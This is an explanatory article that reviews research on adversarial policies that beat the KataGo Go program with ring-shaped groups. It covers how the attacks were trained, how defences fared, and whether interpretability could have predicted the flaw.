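# Could internal analysis have predicted the blind spots of superhuman Go programs?

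## Go, KataGo and what counts as a prediction

KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. In late 2022, researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports that this adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. The adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

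KataGo is built around a neural network that anyone can download, and every number it computes can be inspected. The study of these numbers is called interpretability, and one hope is that it will expose dangerous flaws in AI systems before somebody exploits them. The ring is a good test of that hope because the flaw was large and the network was public. Could someone who studied the network's internals have found the flaw before the attacker did? Answering this requires some knowledge of Go and of how KataGo works, and a fairly strict definition of "before".

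### Stones, liberties and races

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. At the end, each player scores one point for every crossing point their stones occupy or surround, and White typically gets 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board, not diagonally, form a group. An empty point next to a group is a liberty of that group. When the opponent fills the last liberty, every stone in the group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

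An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with only one eye can still be captured, because the opponent can fill all the liberties outside and then play into the eye as the capturing move. Two separate eyes make the group safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone played into either has no liberties. Players call a group alive if it can get two eyes or otherwise avoid capture for good, and dead if it cannot. They often leave dead stones on the board until the end, since both sides can see how the fight would go. A lot of skill at Go is seeing early whether a group is alive or dead.

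In a capturing race, two neighbouring groups of opposite colours have no eyes and no room to make them, so each can survive only by capturing the other. In the position below, X is Black, O is White, a dot is an empty point, and row 1 is the edge of the board. The outer stones connect to groups that are already alive.

```
4  O O O X X X
3  O . X O . X
2  O . X O . X
1  O . X O . X
   a b c d e f
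```

The three black stones in column c have three liberties, all in column b. The three white stones in column d also have three, all in column e. If Black starts, Black plays e1, White b1, Black e2 and White b2. Both groups are then in atari with Black to play, and Black captures at e3. If White starts, White captures first. With a fourth liberty, either group would win the race even if the opponent started.

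The outcome therefore depends on counting the liberties correctly. If it is Black's turn and Black wrongly counts four liberties in column b, Black may decide the stones are safe and play elsewhere, which lets White start the race and win it.

### Branches and rings

Most groups branch like a tree. Start at one stone, follow the connections outward, and every path comes to an end. A cyclic group closes into a large ring instead, usually around enemy stones, and a path along it leads back to where it began. (A solid square of four stones is also a loop of sorts, but it has nothing inside.) Here is a small ring in open space:

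```
. . . . . . .
. X X X X X .
. X . . . X .
. X . O . X .
. X . . . X .
. X X X X X .
. . . . . . .
```

The ring has 16 stones and 28 liberties, 20 outside and 8 inside. To capture it, White would have to fill all of them, which could happen only if White had strong stones on both sides of the ring. If the black stone in the middle of the top row is removed, the remaining 15 stones still form one group, with 27 liberties. A person would find these liberties about as easy to count, even though the loop is now open, but a neural network may not handle both shapes equally well.

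### How KataGo works

KataGo learns by self-play. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how the program starts from random moves, uses no human games, and trains its network on the games it plays against itself. The improved network then plays the next batch. The main training run in 2019 took 19 days on up to 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. The network learned about Go only from positions reached in self-play.

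The network is a residual convolutional network. A convolution computes a new value for each point of the board from the values at that point and its immediate neighbours. A residual block does this twice and adds the result to its input, so an ordinary block can carry information two points across the board. Two or three of the blocks also contain global pooling, which takes the average and maximum of some values over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. Wu's largest network had 20 blocks. The one Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of 256 channels each (a channel is a board-sized grid of numbers), and KataGo's developers had by then used more than 15,000 processor-days for training.

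Three of KataGo's outputs matter here. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move. The value output predicts the winner. The ownership output predicts who will own each point at the end, on a scale from 1 for the player to move to −1 for the opponent. Wu added the ownership output to speed up learning. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the training signal can identify that corner instead of only recording the loss. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo does not use the ownership output to choose its moves. The output is still very useful when looking for flaws, because it shows which groups of stones the network predicts will survive.

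Wu also gave the network some hand-made input features. Besides the positions of the stones and the recent moves, the input marks ladders (chains of forced ataris that end in capture), areas that are safe even if the opponent moves any number of times in a row, and stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. It has no mark for four or more, so a group with 4 liberties looks the same in those features as one with 28, and the network's own layers have to compute any finer count. Wu's list describes the 2019 networks and may not fully apply to the 40-block one.

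When it plays, KataGo adds a tree search. It explores possible continuations one position at a time, and the number of positions it evaluates before a move is its number of visits. At every branching point the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1 \, P(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(c)}$$

where *V(c)* is the average evaluation of the positions already searched beyond that move, *P(c)* is the policy output's probability for it, *N(c)* is how often the search has tried it, and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the same count summed over all the moves available there. The constant 1.1 is the 2019 setting.

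The search depends heavily on the network. After 1,000 visits, an untried move with a policy probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of about 0.0035. A move with a probability of 0.3 that the search has already tried 500 times still gets about 0.021, six times as much. If the policy gives a very low probability to the one move that saves a group, and the value output still rates the position as won, the search may take a very long time to try that move. More visits help, but the search still starts from the network's estimates.

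### How strong it is

Wang and colleagues rate the policy without search as competitive with top professionals in one passage and as comparable to a top-100 European player in another. There is less doubt about the program's strength with search. They estimate that the 40-block network is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits it is far beyond them, though each move then takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

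A 2026 match is weaker evidence against this than it may seem. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, presented the win as fresh proof of human potential, ten years after the program AlphaGo had shaken the Go world. But Shin had a two-stone handicap, with two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, values that at a lead of about 17 points. Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

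Even with a 17-point start, Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. He then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. In the second game, he planned to shrink the open space early and protect his lead. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong business paper 信報財經新聞, describes the third game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting. Three games are a small sample, but someone who needs a 17-point start to win two of them is not yet KataGo's equal at ordinary Go. With the cyclic attack, by contrast, one of Wang's co-authors beat a KataGo bot after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

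That gap is why people speak of a blind spot, a class of positions that the network misjudges badly and consistently even though it plays very well elsewhere.

### Looking inside the network

An activation is a number that the network computes on the way from the board to its outputs. On a full-sized board, each channel holds 361 activations, one for each point, so the 256 channels that a block outputs hold 92,416. Together, the 40 blocks output about 3.7 million activations for a single position, and none of them is labeled.

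One way to attach labels is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. The researcher has to think of the concept first. For example, the researcher might collect ten thousand positions, mark each stone according to whether its group has more than five liberties, and train the probe to predict the mark from the 256 activations at that point. If the probe also does well on positions it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the network, though the network may not use it.

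A contrast pair is two positions that differ in one feature and as little as possible otherwise, such as the ring above with and without its top middle stone. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on a similar pair of full-board positions, where removing a single stone breaks the ring. Any activation that differs strongly between the two positions may be related to rings, but it may also reflect something else that changes with the stone.

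To find out whether the network uses an activation, a researcher has to change that activation, run the rest of the network and observe the output. This is called a causal intervention. For example, the researcher could copy a channel's values from the network's run on the broken ring into its run on the intact ring. If the ownership output then switches from "survives" to "captured", the channel affects the network's judgement. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because other channels may carry the same information.

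### The standard for an advance warning

Wang and colleagues remark that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game this complex. That is true, and anyone could have written it in 2019, but it would not have helped anyone find the weak spots because it doesn't indicate where to look.

A warning has to identify a class of positions specific enough to test, such as "large ring-shaped groups", which could be tested in an afternoon. "Unusual positions" is too vague. A list of ten thousand suspicious patterns that included the ring would also be of little use unless the method ranked the ring near the top.

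A prediction also has to give the direction of the error. A program that underrates the safety of its rings wastes occasional moves on needless defence, while one that overrates it leaves a dying group undefended and loses all of it. KataGo made the second error, typically predicting a win with over 99 percent confidence until shortly before the capture. Someone who knew only that the network was unreliable about rings would not have known whether an opponent could exploit it.

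Lastly, the warning must rest only on evidence available before the cyclic adversary appeared in late 2022, which excludes any game lost to an attacker. This still leaves much to analyze, because KataGo's code and its networks from every stage of training were public.

The contrast pair shows how a warning differs from an explanation after the fact. Wang and colleagues had watched KataGo repeatedly lose ring-shaped groups, so they built a pair of positions around a ring and looked for activations that differed. This was a reasonable way to seek an explanation, but they already knew from the lost games which shape to test. A researcher in 2021 could instead have trained a probe to read liberty counts and run it on groups of many shapes. If its readings were too high on closed rings, and the ownership output was too confident about the same groups, the researcher could have written "KataGo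 overrates the safety of its large rings" without having seen an attack. Both cases involve the same network and similar measurements, but only the 2021 researcher would have learned from the analysis that rings were the weakness.

Experiments on the old KataGo network can still show what internal analysis could have found in 2021, because the network has not changed. But today's experimenters know about the blind spot, and that knowledge can influence which concepts they test for. Liberties and ladders were already candidates well before 2022, since Wu had built them into the network's input. Probably nobody was considering "belongs to a closed ring", so a researcher who trains a probe for it now is using knowledge that came from the attack.

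## How the attacks were found and how they survived the defences

Wang and colleagues found the ring by training an opponent against KataGo, without looking inside the program. The opponent could submit any board position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but it had no access to the activations or the weights (the numbers adjusted during training). They call this gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access, and anyone who downloads KataGo has more.

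### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo normally learns by playing itself, so both sides improve together. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, which kept making the same mistakes however often it lost. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's turns would have taught it to play like KataGo.

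The adversary also needed a different kind of search. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies because the opponent is a copy of itself, but against KataGo those predictions would often be wrong. Suppose a move threatens thirty stones that any decent player would defend. An ordinary search predicts the defence and rejects the move, but if KataGo's policy output gives the defence a probability of only 1 percent, the threat will nearly always work. The adversary's search therefore draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy output. On the adversary's turns, it follows the usual rule, using the values and probabilities from the adversary's own network.

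Modelling the victim without search is exact if the victim plays without search, and underestimates it otherwise. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs a full search for the victim at each of its turns in the adversary's search. This is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they trained with the faster version. The adversary lost some games as a result. In five games against KataGo with a million visits per move, it trapped a ring and then let it escape. The more accurate search found the winning move in all five positions, though in one it had to simulate the victim with 100,000 visits.

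The adversary's network had only 6 blocks of 96 channels and started with random weights. An untrained network loses every game to KataGo and can't learn much from a long run of losses. Extra training targets such as ownership helped, as they do in KataGo's own training, and so did a curriculum. The adversary started against a weak early KataGo network and moved on to a later one once it won more than half its games. The run that produced the ring went through eleven networks in this way, all playing without search. Wang and colleagues then kept the last and strongest network and raised its visits in steps from 2 to 131,072, requiring a 75 percent win rate before each new step.

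### From premature passing to the ring

The first run found a more trivial exploit. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The rules common in computer Go skip this step and score the board more or less as it stands, so a dead stone left inside an area can stop that area from counting. The adversary secured one corner, left weak stones around the rest of the board, and waited for KataGo to pass. Then it passed too and won on the score.

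This worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training had taken the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a graphics processor used in data centres, or about 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make KataGo behave like a human player, and KataGo had trained under the rules they used. This counts against the suspicion some people had that KataGo was only following human custom when it passed in positions where a person might well pass. With only 32 visits per move, however, KataGo stopped losing to this adversary.

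Wang and colleagues patched the flaw by hand so that KataGo could not pass until its only remaining legal moves lay inside territory that it could not lose. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, so the patch hardly changed KataGo's ordinary strength. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched program, and it found the ring.

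No part of the procedure referred to rings, groups or liberties. After the patch blocked the easiest way to win, the adversary learned another through training. Wang and colleagues write that they learned Go programs had trouble with ring-shaped groups only after training this adversary.

### One game

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed closely, the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build the bait, a small square group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge, which left KataGo the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helped the adversary later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already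 strong.

From move 74, the adversary used its supposedly dead stones to set up an encirclement. Over about the next hundred moves, KataGo's stones formed a ring around the bait while the adversary's white stones surrounded the ring. The adversary could then fill the ring's liberties from both sides.

Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The saving moves were simple enough that someone who had played for a few months might have found one. After move 189, the ring could not be saved, and KataGo had no chance of making up the loss in the remaining 109 moves.

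In games like this, KataGo's predicted chance of winning often collapses only one move before the capture. The ring has usually been beyond saving for several moves by then, so the network is still predicting an almost certain win in a lost position. Sometimes the estimate swings wildly first, as it did in one game between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. A ko is a spot where the players could capture single stones back and forth forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. The adversary's estimates in the same games change more slowly and are less confident.

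### How much search helps

Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 of its games against the finished adversary. At 4,096 visits per move, it lost 1,007 of 1,052, or 95.7 percent. The unpatched KataGo lost 973 of 1,000 at the same setting, which is the 97.3 percent usually quoted. More visits helped slowly, with the adversary winning 82 percent of its games at a million visits and 72 percent at ten million. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly lie between about 58 and 84 percent.

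To see what the search was missing, the Go expert among Wang's co-authors took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and picked out the last position in each where it could still have won. When the team gave KataGo 50,000 visits in those positions, it preferred a winning move in five of the ten. With 500,000 visits, a search that many users could run, it did so in eight.

But these ten games came from an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary set deeper traps. In 25 games by the older version, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. In 25 games by the finished version against KataGo with ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves after. If the search has five moves to consider at each turn, two extra moves multiply the number of lines by 25.

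Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that the finished adversary had won against KataGo playing with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is around a hundred times what is typical in tournaments between programs, so faster hardware is unlikely to solve the problem soon.

The finished adversary took 2,223 processor-days to train. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training took at least 15,881, so the adversary used at most 14 percent as much. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, raised the estimate for KataGo to 21,681, which lowers the figure to about 10 percent. Much of the adversary's compute went into the last stages of training, against victims whose searches were compute-intensive.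 An earlier version had used about half as much compute and already won 94 percent of its games at 4,096 visits.

### What came before the ring

The adversary beat the patched KataGo in other ways before it used the ring. The team's Go expert sampled games at intervals of about a tenth of the adversary's 545-million-step training run. Early on, the adversary beat only the weak early networks, and it captured groups in so many ways that he could find no consistent strategy. These games suggested that KataGo's early networks, playing without search, often misjudge liberties.

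By about 220 million steps, the adversary had developed a pattern of play that beat the strongest network when that network played without search. The adversary let KataGo build a very large group with few liberties and surrounded it with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo's decisive mistake was often to connect two of its groups, which filled one of its own last two liberties. The large group sometimes formed a ring, but usually didn't. The attack almost never won when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

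The adversary mostly used rings from about 270 million training steps onward, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million. Its traps closed too quickly, and search can find a capture that is one or two moves away. The adversary began to win consistently against strong searches only after it learned, toward the end of training, to make rings that were lost several moves before the capture.

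Meanwhile its results against the weakest network got worse. That network plays many needless defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the large group. It probably didn't recognize the danger any better than the strong networks did.

This history affects what an advance warning would have had to contain. At 220 million steps, a fair summary would have been that KataGo without search miscounts the liberties of large groups. Rings turned out to be the form of this problem that persists with search. A researcher who had found a general problem with liberty counts inside the network in 2021 would have been on the right track, but would still have needed a reason to single out rings. Reaching this stage by attack also took little compute. Tseng and colleagues put the training of a version from 227 million steps at 164 processor-days, less than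 1 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and any internal method would have to compete with that.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the same attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the online server KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

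He first places a group as bait where the program is likely to surround it. He then surrounds the ring of stones the program builds around the bait, and makes the ring's capture certain before the program defends. Throughout, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In his game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the bait was in place by move 36. By move 95 he had made closing the ring KataGo's best move, so building a ring is not necessarily a mistake. KataGo's mistake was failing to defend the ring afterwards. He had surrounded it by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

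The trained adversary also won a few games against programs it had not trained against. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) and ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook's researchers, in 5 of 142 (3.5 percent). These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. In ordinary play the adversary is a beginner that reached about 17 kyu in more than 2,300 public games on KGS, and a player at that level should practically never beat either program.

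Other people have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, which is closed to outside inspection. Tseng and colleagues trained a program around a transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, and a retrained adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The flaw therefore can't be specific to one network's weights, and a researcher could have looked for it inside any of the open programs.

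### Teaching KataGo about rings

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began starting about 0.08 percent of its self-play training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. He picked the positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent hours adding contrasting versions, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. As online players found other kinds of ring, he added those too, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

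This worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo's newest 60-block network lost only 118 of 2,000 games to it without search, and none of 400 with search. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days, this time against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but in the middle of one side instead of the corner. The extra training also lowered its win rate against the old network from 97 to 56 percent.

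Tseng and colleagues tested attacks against later networks and a second defence. The table gives the main results, including the earlier ones by Wang and colleagues. The last column shows an adversary's total training, including that of the versions it started from, as a share of its victim's training.

| KataGo network | Adversary's method | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
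|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023, seeded positions | ring at the side of the board | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | ring around a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | ring around a fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
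| May 2024, more seeded positions | large oblong ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, more seeded positions | large oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of defence | ring around a very small group | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of defence | ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of defence | ring with many stones in atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of defence | ring after several opening passes | 512 | 91% | 9% |

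The December 2023 network had received about 3.3 times as much training on seeded positions as the May network. The adversary that beat it made almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeded positions had already taught KataGo to handle most other shapes. The attack was hard for a person to copy, and Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win once against KataGo at 512 visits.

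In February 2024 Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network. Tseng and colleagues later tried both adversaries against the May 2024 network. The ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. They then trained a new adversary, which won with a larger, longer ring. It needed only 293 processor-days of training beyond the version it started from, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped. Pelrine found this attack much easier to copy, and on his third attempt he beat the December network at 4,096 visits.

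KataGo learned to defend against each ring it trained on but remained vulnerable to others. People who know how to stop one of these attacks can stop all of them, usually by capturing the bait first, since it has few liberties and cannot escape. KataGo evidently did not learn anything that general from the seeded positions.

### The gift attack

The gift attack in the table does not use rings. Tseng and colleagues wanted to encourage a new kind of attack, so they started training this adversary from the early version at 227 million steps, before it attacked mainly with rings.

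The trick depends on a rule called superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. A minimal version looks like this, with KataGo as X, the adversary as O, and row 1 at the edge of the board:

```
2  O O O X X
1  O . X . X
   a b c d e
```

Suppose the O group has one eye elsewhere and needs a second to live. It can't make one here. If O plays b1, X connects at d1. O can't play d1 instead, because the stone would have no liberties. X can therefore leave the position alone, and the O group stays dead.

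In the gift attack, X plays b1 anyway. Its two stones at b1 and c1 now have a single liberty at d1, so O plays there and captures both. X can't capture the stone at d1 by playing c1, because that would recreate the position in the diagram, which superko forbids. X has to play somewhere else first. O then plays c1, which turns b1 into a second eye and makes the dead group alive. In a real game, KataGo can lose a large area this way.

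The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules and its input marks the moves that superko forbids. Giving away the two stones would gain it nothing under other rules either. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, says KataGo gives them away "inexplicably".

The attack is weaker than the ring in that its win rate drops sharply once KataGo has more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could reproduce it only when KataGo ran without a real search. He explains that the program has to search the area enough to favour the gift, but not enough to find what follows. With a ring, less search in the area always helps the attacker.

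After Tseng and colleagues told Wu about the attack, he tried the positions on older KataGo networks, which also misjudged them. So KataGo had at least two quite different blind spots, and the second had probably been there for years. A researcher who had fully explained the ring would have had no particular reason to expect the gift.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer wanted to keep its ordinary play strong, and seeding a few positions by hand changed its training only mildly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained the undefended 2022 network more heavily against the attack, with 18 percent of its games against the original ring adversary and the rest against itself. When the network's results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary until it won again or the budget ran out. They repeated this nine times.

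In every round, the defender soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the current adversary at 256 visits, and it stayed resistant to all the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100 percent, even against opponents that play Go very badly. It also became somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of its games to the undefended network when both had 4,096 visits.

All nine adversaries used rings, which differed mostly in the stones inside. One adversary surrounded a small living group, the next a very large one, and later ones put kos in the middle. The ninth adversary left a compact diamond of stones there and won 42 percent of its games against the final defender, even at 65,536 visits. A person would hardly notice most of these differences, and they don't make the attack harder to stop.

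The ninth adversary also won 36 percent of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, although it had never trained against that network. Wu and Tseng's group had defended their networks differently, but both still had some of the same weakness.

The defender had faced only one line of opponents, so Tseng and colleagues also tested it against new ones. One started from the early version at 227 million steps and had no access to the intermediate defenders. It still attacked a ring of the defender's stones, but an unusual one held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one point, the owner connects on the other, so the joint is normally very safe. The adversary surrounded the ring and then threatened to cut a joint. The defender connected, which filled one of the ring's last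 liberties, and lost the entire ring on the next move. It could instead have captured one of the adversary's many stones in atari.

Another fresh adversary began its games by passing several times. *Iterated adversarial training*, also on the project's website, shows a game in which the adversary places its first stone on move 9. Its makers aren't sure what the passing achieves. One of their guesses is that the unusual number of stones presents the network with positions unlike those in its training.

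Both fresh adversaries were much weaker when the network searched more. At 4,096 visits, the first won 4 percent of its games and the second 5 percent. This could mean that the nine rounds had made the network fairly safe at high visits, except against the ninth adversary. But the original ring adversary also made little progress for several hundred processor-days before improving abruptly, so a stalled run is weak evidence that no attack exists.

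The other difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 processor-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Teaching KataGo to resist a known attack takes relatively little computation, so an internal method would be most useful for finding the next one.

In both projects, the researchers found every new variant by training another adversary. By 2023 they knew that rings were the weak point, they had every network on their own machines, and Wang's team had already compared activations on intact and broken rings. Neither paper reports trying to predict which ring would beat the next network, so they are not evidence that such predictions fail. But even someone who had been told about rings would still have had to predict which one would work.

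### KataGo's networks since May 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is now more than two years old. It belonged to an 18-block series. They did not move on to the larger 28-block series, which began in the same month, because their modified software could not yet run it. In July 2026, KataGo's training site listed a still larger network from April, with 40 blocks of 768 channels, as its strongest.

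Nobody seems to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against either of these larger types. The ratings on the site can't replace such a test, because they come from games between KataGo's own networks, and a weakness that all those networks share will not show up in the ratings. Shin Jin-seo's two handicap wins can't replace it either, because they came in ordinary territorial games.

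In the older results, the best ring attacks at 4,096 visits won 97 percent of their games against the undefended network, then 47, 65 and 75 percent against its three successors. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so these numbers don't form a clean trend, but they don't show KataGo becoming steadily safer. A new adversary would probably find a ring that also beats today's networks, at least at moderate numbers of visits, though this is a guess until someone trains one.

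## Warning signs before the attack and tests that need no internals

Go players reported strange mistakes by superhuman programs for years before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary. They usually posted online a position they had seen a program misplay. A few of these positions resembled the ring-shaped groups that the adversary exploited, and one person seems to have already known that programs misplayed rings.

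### Large groups and odd shapes

Some of the most relevant reports concern Leela Zero, an open-source replica of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero whose development stopped in 2021. Issue 877 on its public bug tracker contains positions in which Leela Zero missed that a large group was in atari, or would be after a certain move. Leela Zero's input doesn't include liberty counts. While developing KataGo, Wu found that networks could easily count the liberties of small groups but had difficulty with large ones, especially sprawling ones. As far as he could tell, these blind spots disappeared once he added liberty counts to the input.

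That was probably too optimistic. KataGo's liberty marks only go up to three, so they help when a large group is about to be captured but not ten moves earlier. But the strongest ring attacks had already doomed the group several moves before capturing it.

By late 2019, Wu was describing the problem more broadly in *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. He called large-scale fights and blind spots for specific unusual shapes "known weaknesses" of superhuman programs. His example was problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron, a Japanese collection from 1713, in which huge groups race to capture each other. Earlier programs and KataGo's June 2019 version missed many of the key moves. Wu then trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting about 70 percent of its games from positions in the problem. Afterwards it responded to differences of a single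 liberty in the main fights and suggested three new moves. The best human line had given Black a 3-point win, but KataGo now favoured White by one or two points.

Users found other blind spots that persisted despite a lot of search. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a forum user described a game in which Leela Zero, even with 10,000 playouts (roughly the same as visits), overlooked the danger of filling one of its own liberties and estimated its winning chances at up to 90 percent. The ring adversary provoked similar mistakes early in its training. Another user, sunshower, reported that KataGo's top-rated 40-block network of the time chose a game-losing move in a ladder after more than 500,000 playouts. An older KataGo network handled the same ladder correctly, so further training had apparently made KataGo worse at this position while making it stronger overall.

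None of this was an advance warning about rings. "Large groups with unusual shapes" is a better lead than "unusual positions", but it still covers a huge number of positions, and most large groups in KataGo's games cause no trouble.

### When Wu knew about rings

Wang and colleagues list known failures of Go programs, drawn mostly from discussions with Wu. The list includes rings, ladders, liberty counts, certain complicated openings and mirror Go, in which a player copies the opponent's moves across the board. Wang's team added the list in the same revision of their paper that introduced the ring adversary, so it is not evidence that the problem with rings was common knowledge before the attack. They also write that nobody knew an opponent could exploit the weakness consistently.

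Wu describes earlier signs in a post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. Writing when KataGo's training on ring positions had only just begun, he recalls testing ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and finding that both had a lot of trouble with cyclic groups. He adds that two-headed dragons had turned out a few years earlier to be a frequent source of misjudgements.

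A two-headed dragon is a ring of stones that stays alive with eyes that would be false in an ordinary group. An eye is false if the stones around it are connected only through the eye. The opponent can then threaten some of those stones and force the owner to fill the eye. In a two-headed dragon, the stones are also connected around the ring, so two such eyes can be enough to keep the group alive.

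In early 2023, Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on the forum Life in 19x19 that the weakness was first found "in like 2020 or 2021". He had then tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, the open program MiniGo, and all misjudged rings in the same way.

This is one person's memory, and neither post links to a record from 2020 or 2021. But Wu is probably right, at least roughly, because the two accounts agree and he had no obvious reason to say he had known about a flaw in his own program if he hadn't. If so, at least one person was already thinking about closed rings before the attack, and a researcher who had asked him in 2021 could have started there. Wu doesn't say who first noticed the problem or how. The ring tests he describes relied on the networks' outputs. He also mentions a colleague's unpublished work on KataGo's activations, but he doesn't connect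 it with the discovery.

Wu, KataGo's developer, may therefore have known about the flaw a year or more before an adversary used it to win 97 percent of its games. The flaw probably looked unimportant because it seldom came up. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Wu estimated that large rings that aren't otherwise safe occur in less than 0.1 percent of games. In top professional play, he could think of only one notable case every few years.

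KataGo's training included some positions chosen to fix blind spots. According to a participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, these positions usually came from professional games in which a human had found a better move than KataGo. Few rings would have entered the training that way. A misjudgement that affects one game in a thousand also does little harm until an opponent deliberately causes it.

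### Earlier stress tests

Other researchers were looking for weaknesses more systematically. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tried to measure how badly a program would do against its worst possible opponent. For a fixed program π, the exploitability is

$$\max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

where *u(π′, π)* is the average result that an opponent π′ gets against the program, and *v\** is the result that the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Finding the best π′ means working through the whole game tree, which is impossible in Go. Timbers and colleagues instead trained one opponent with search and reinforcement learning, and used its result as an estimate. The true exploitability can only be higher, because a better opponent may exist.

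In small games, the method converged to the exact answer. In Go, the trained opponent beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and in 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues report these figures from the 2022 version of the work, and estimate that the replica with 800 visits was between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman in strength. A strong AlphaZero-style program could therefore lose most of its games to an opponent trained against it. But a win rate doesn't show which positions cause the losses, so someone still has to study the games to find them.

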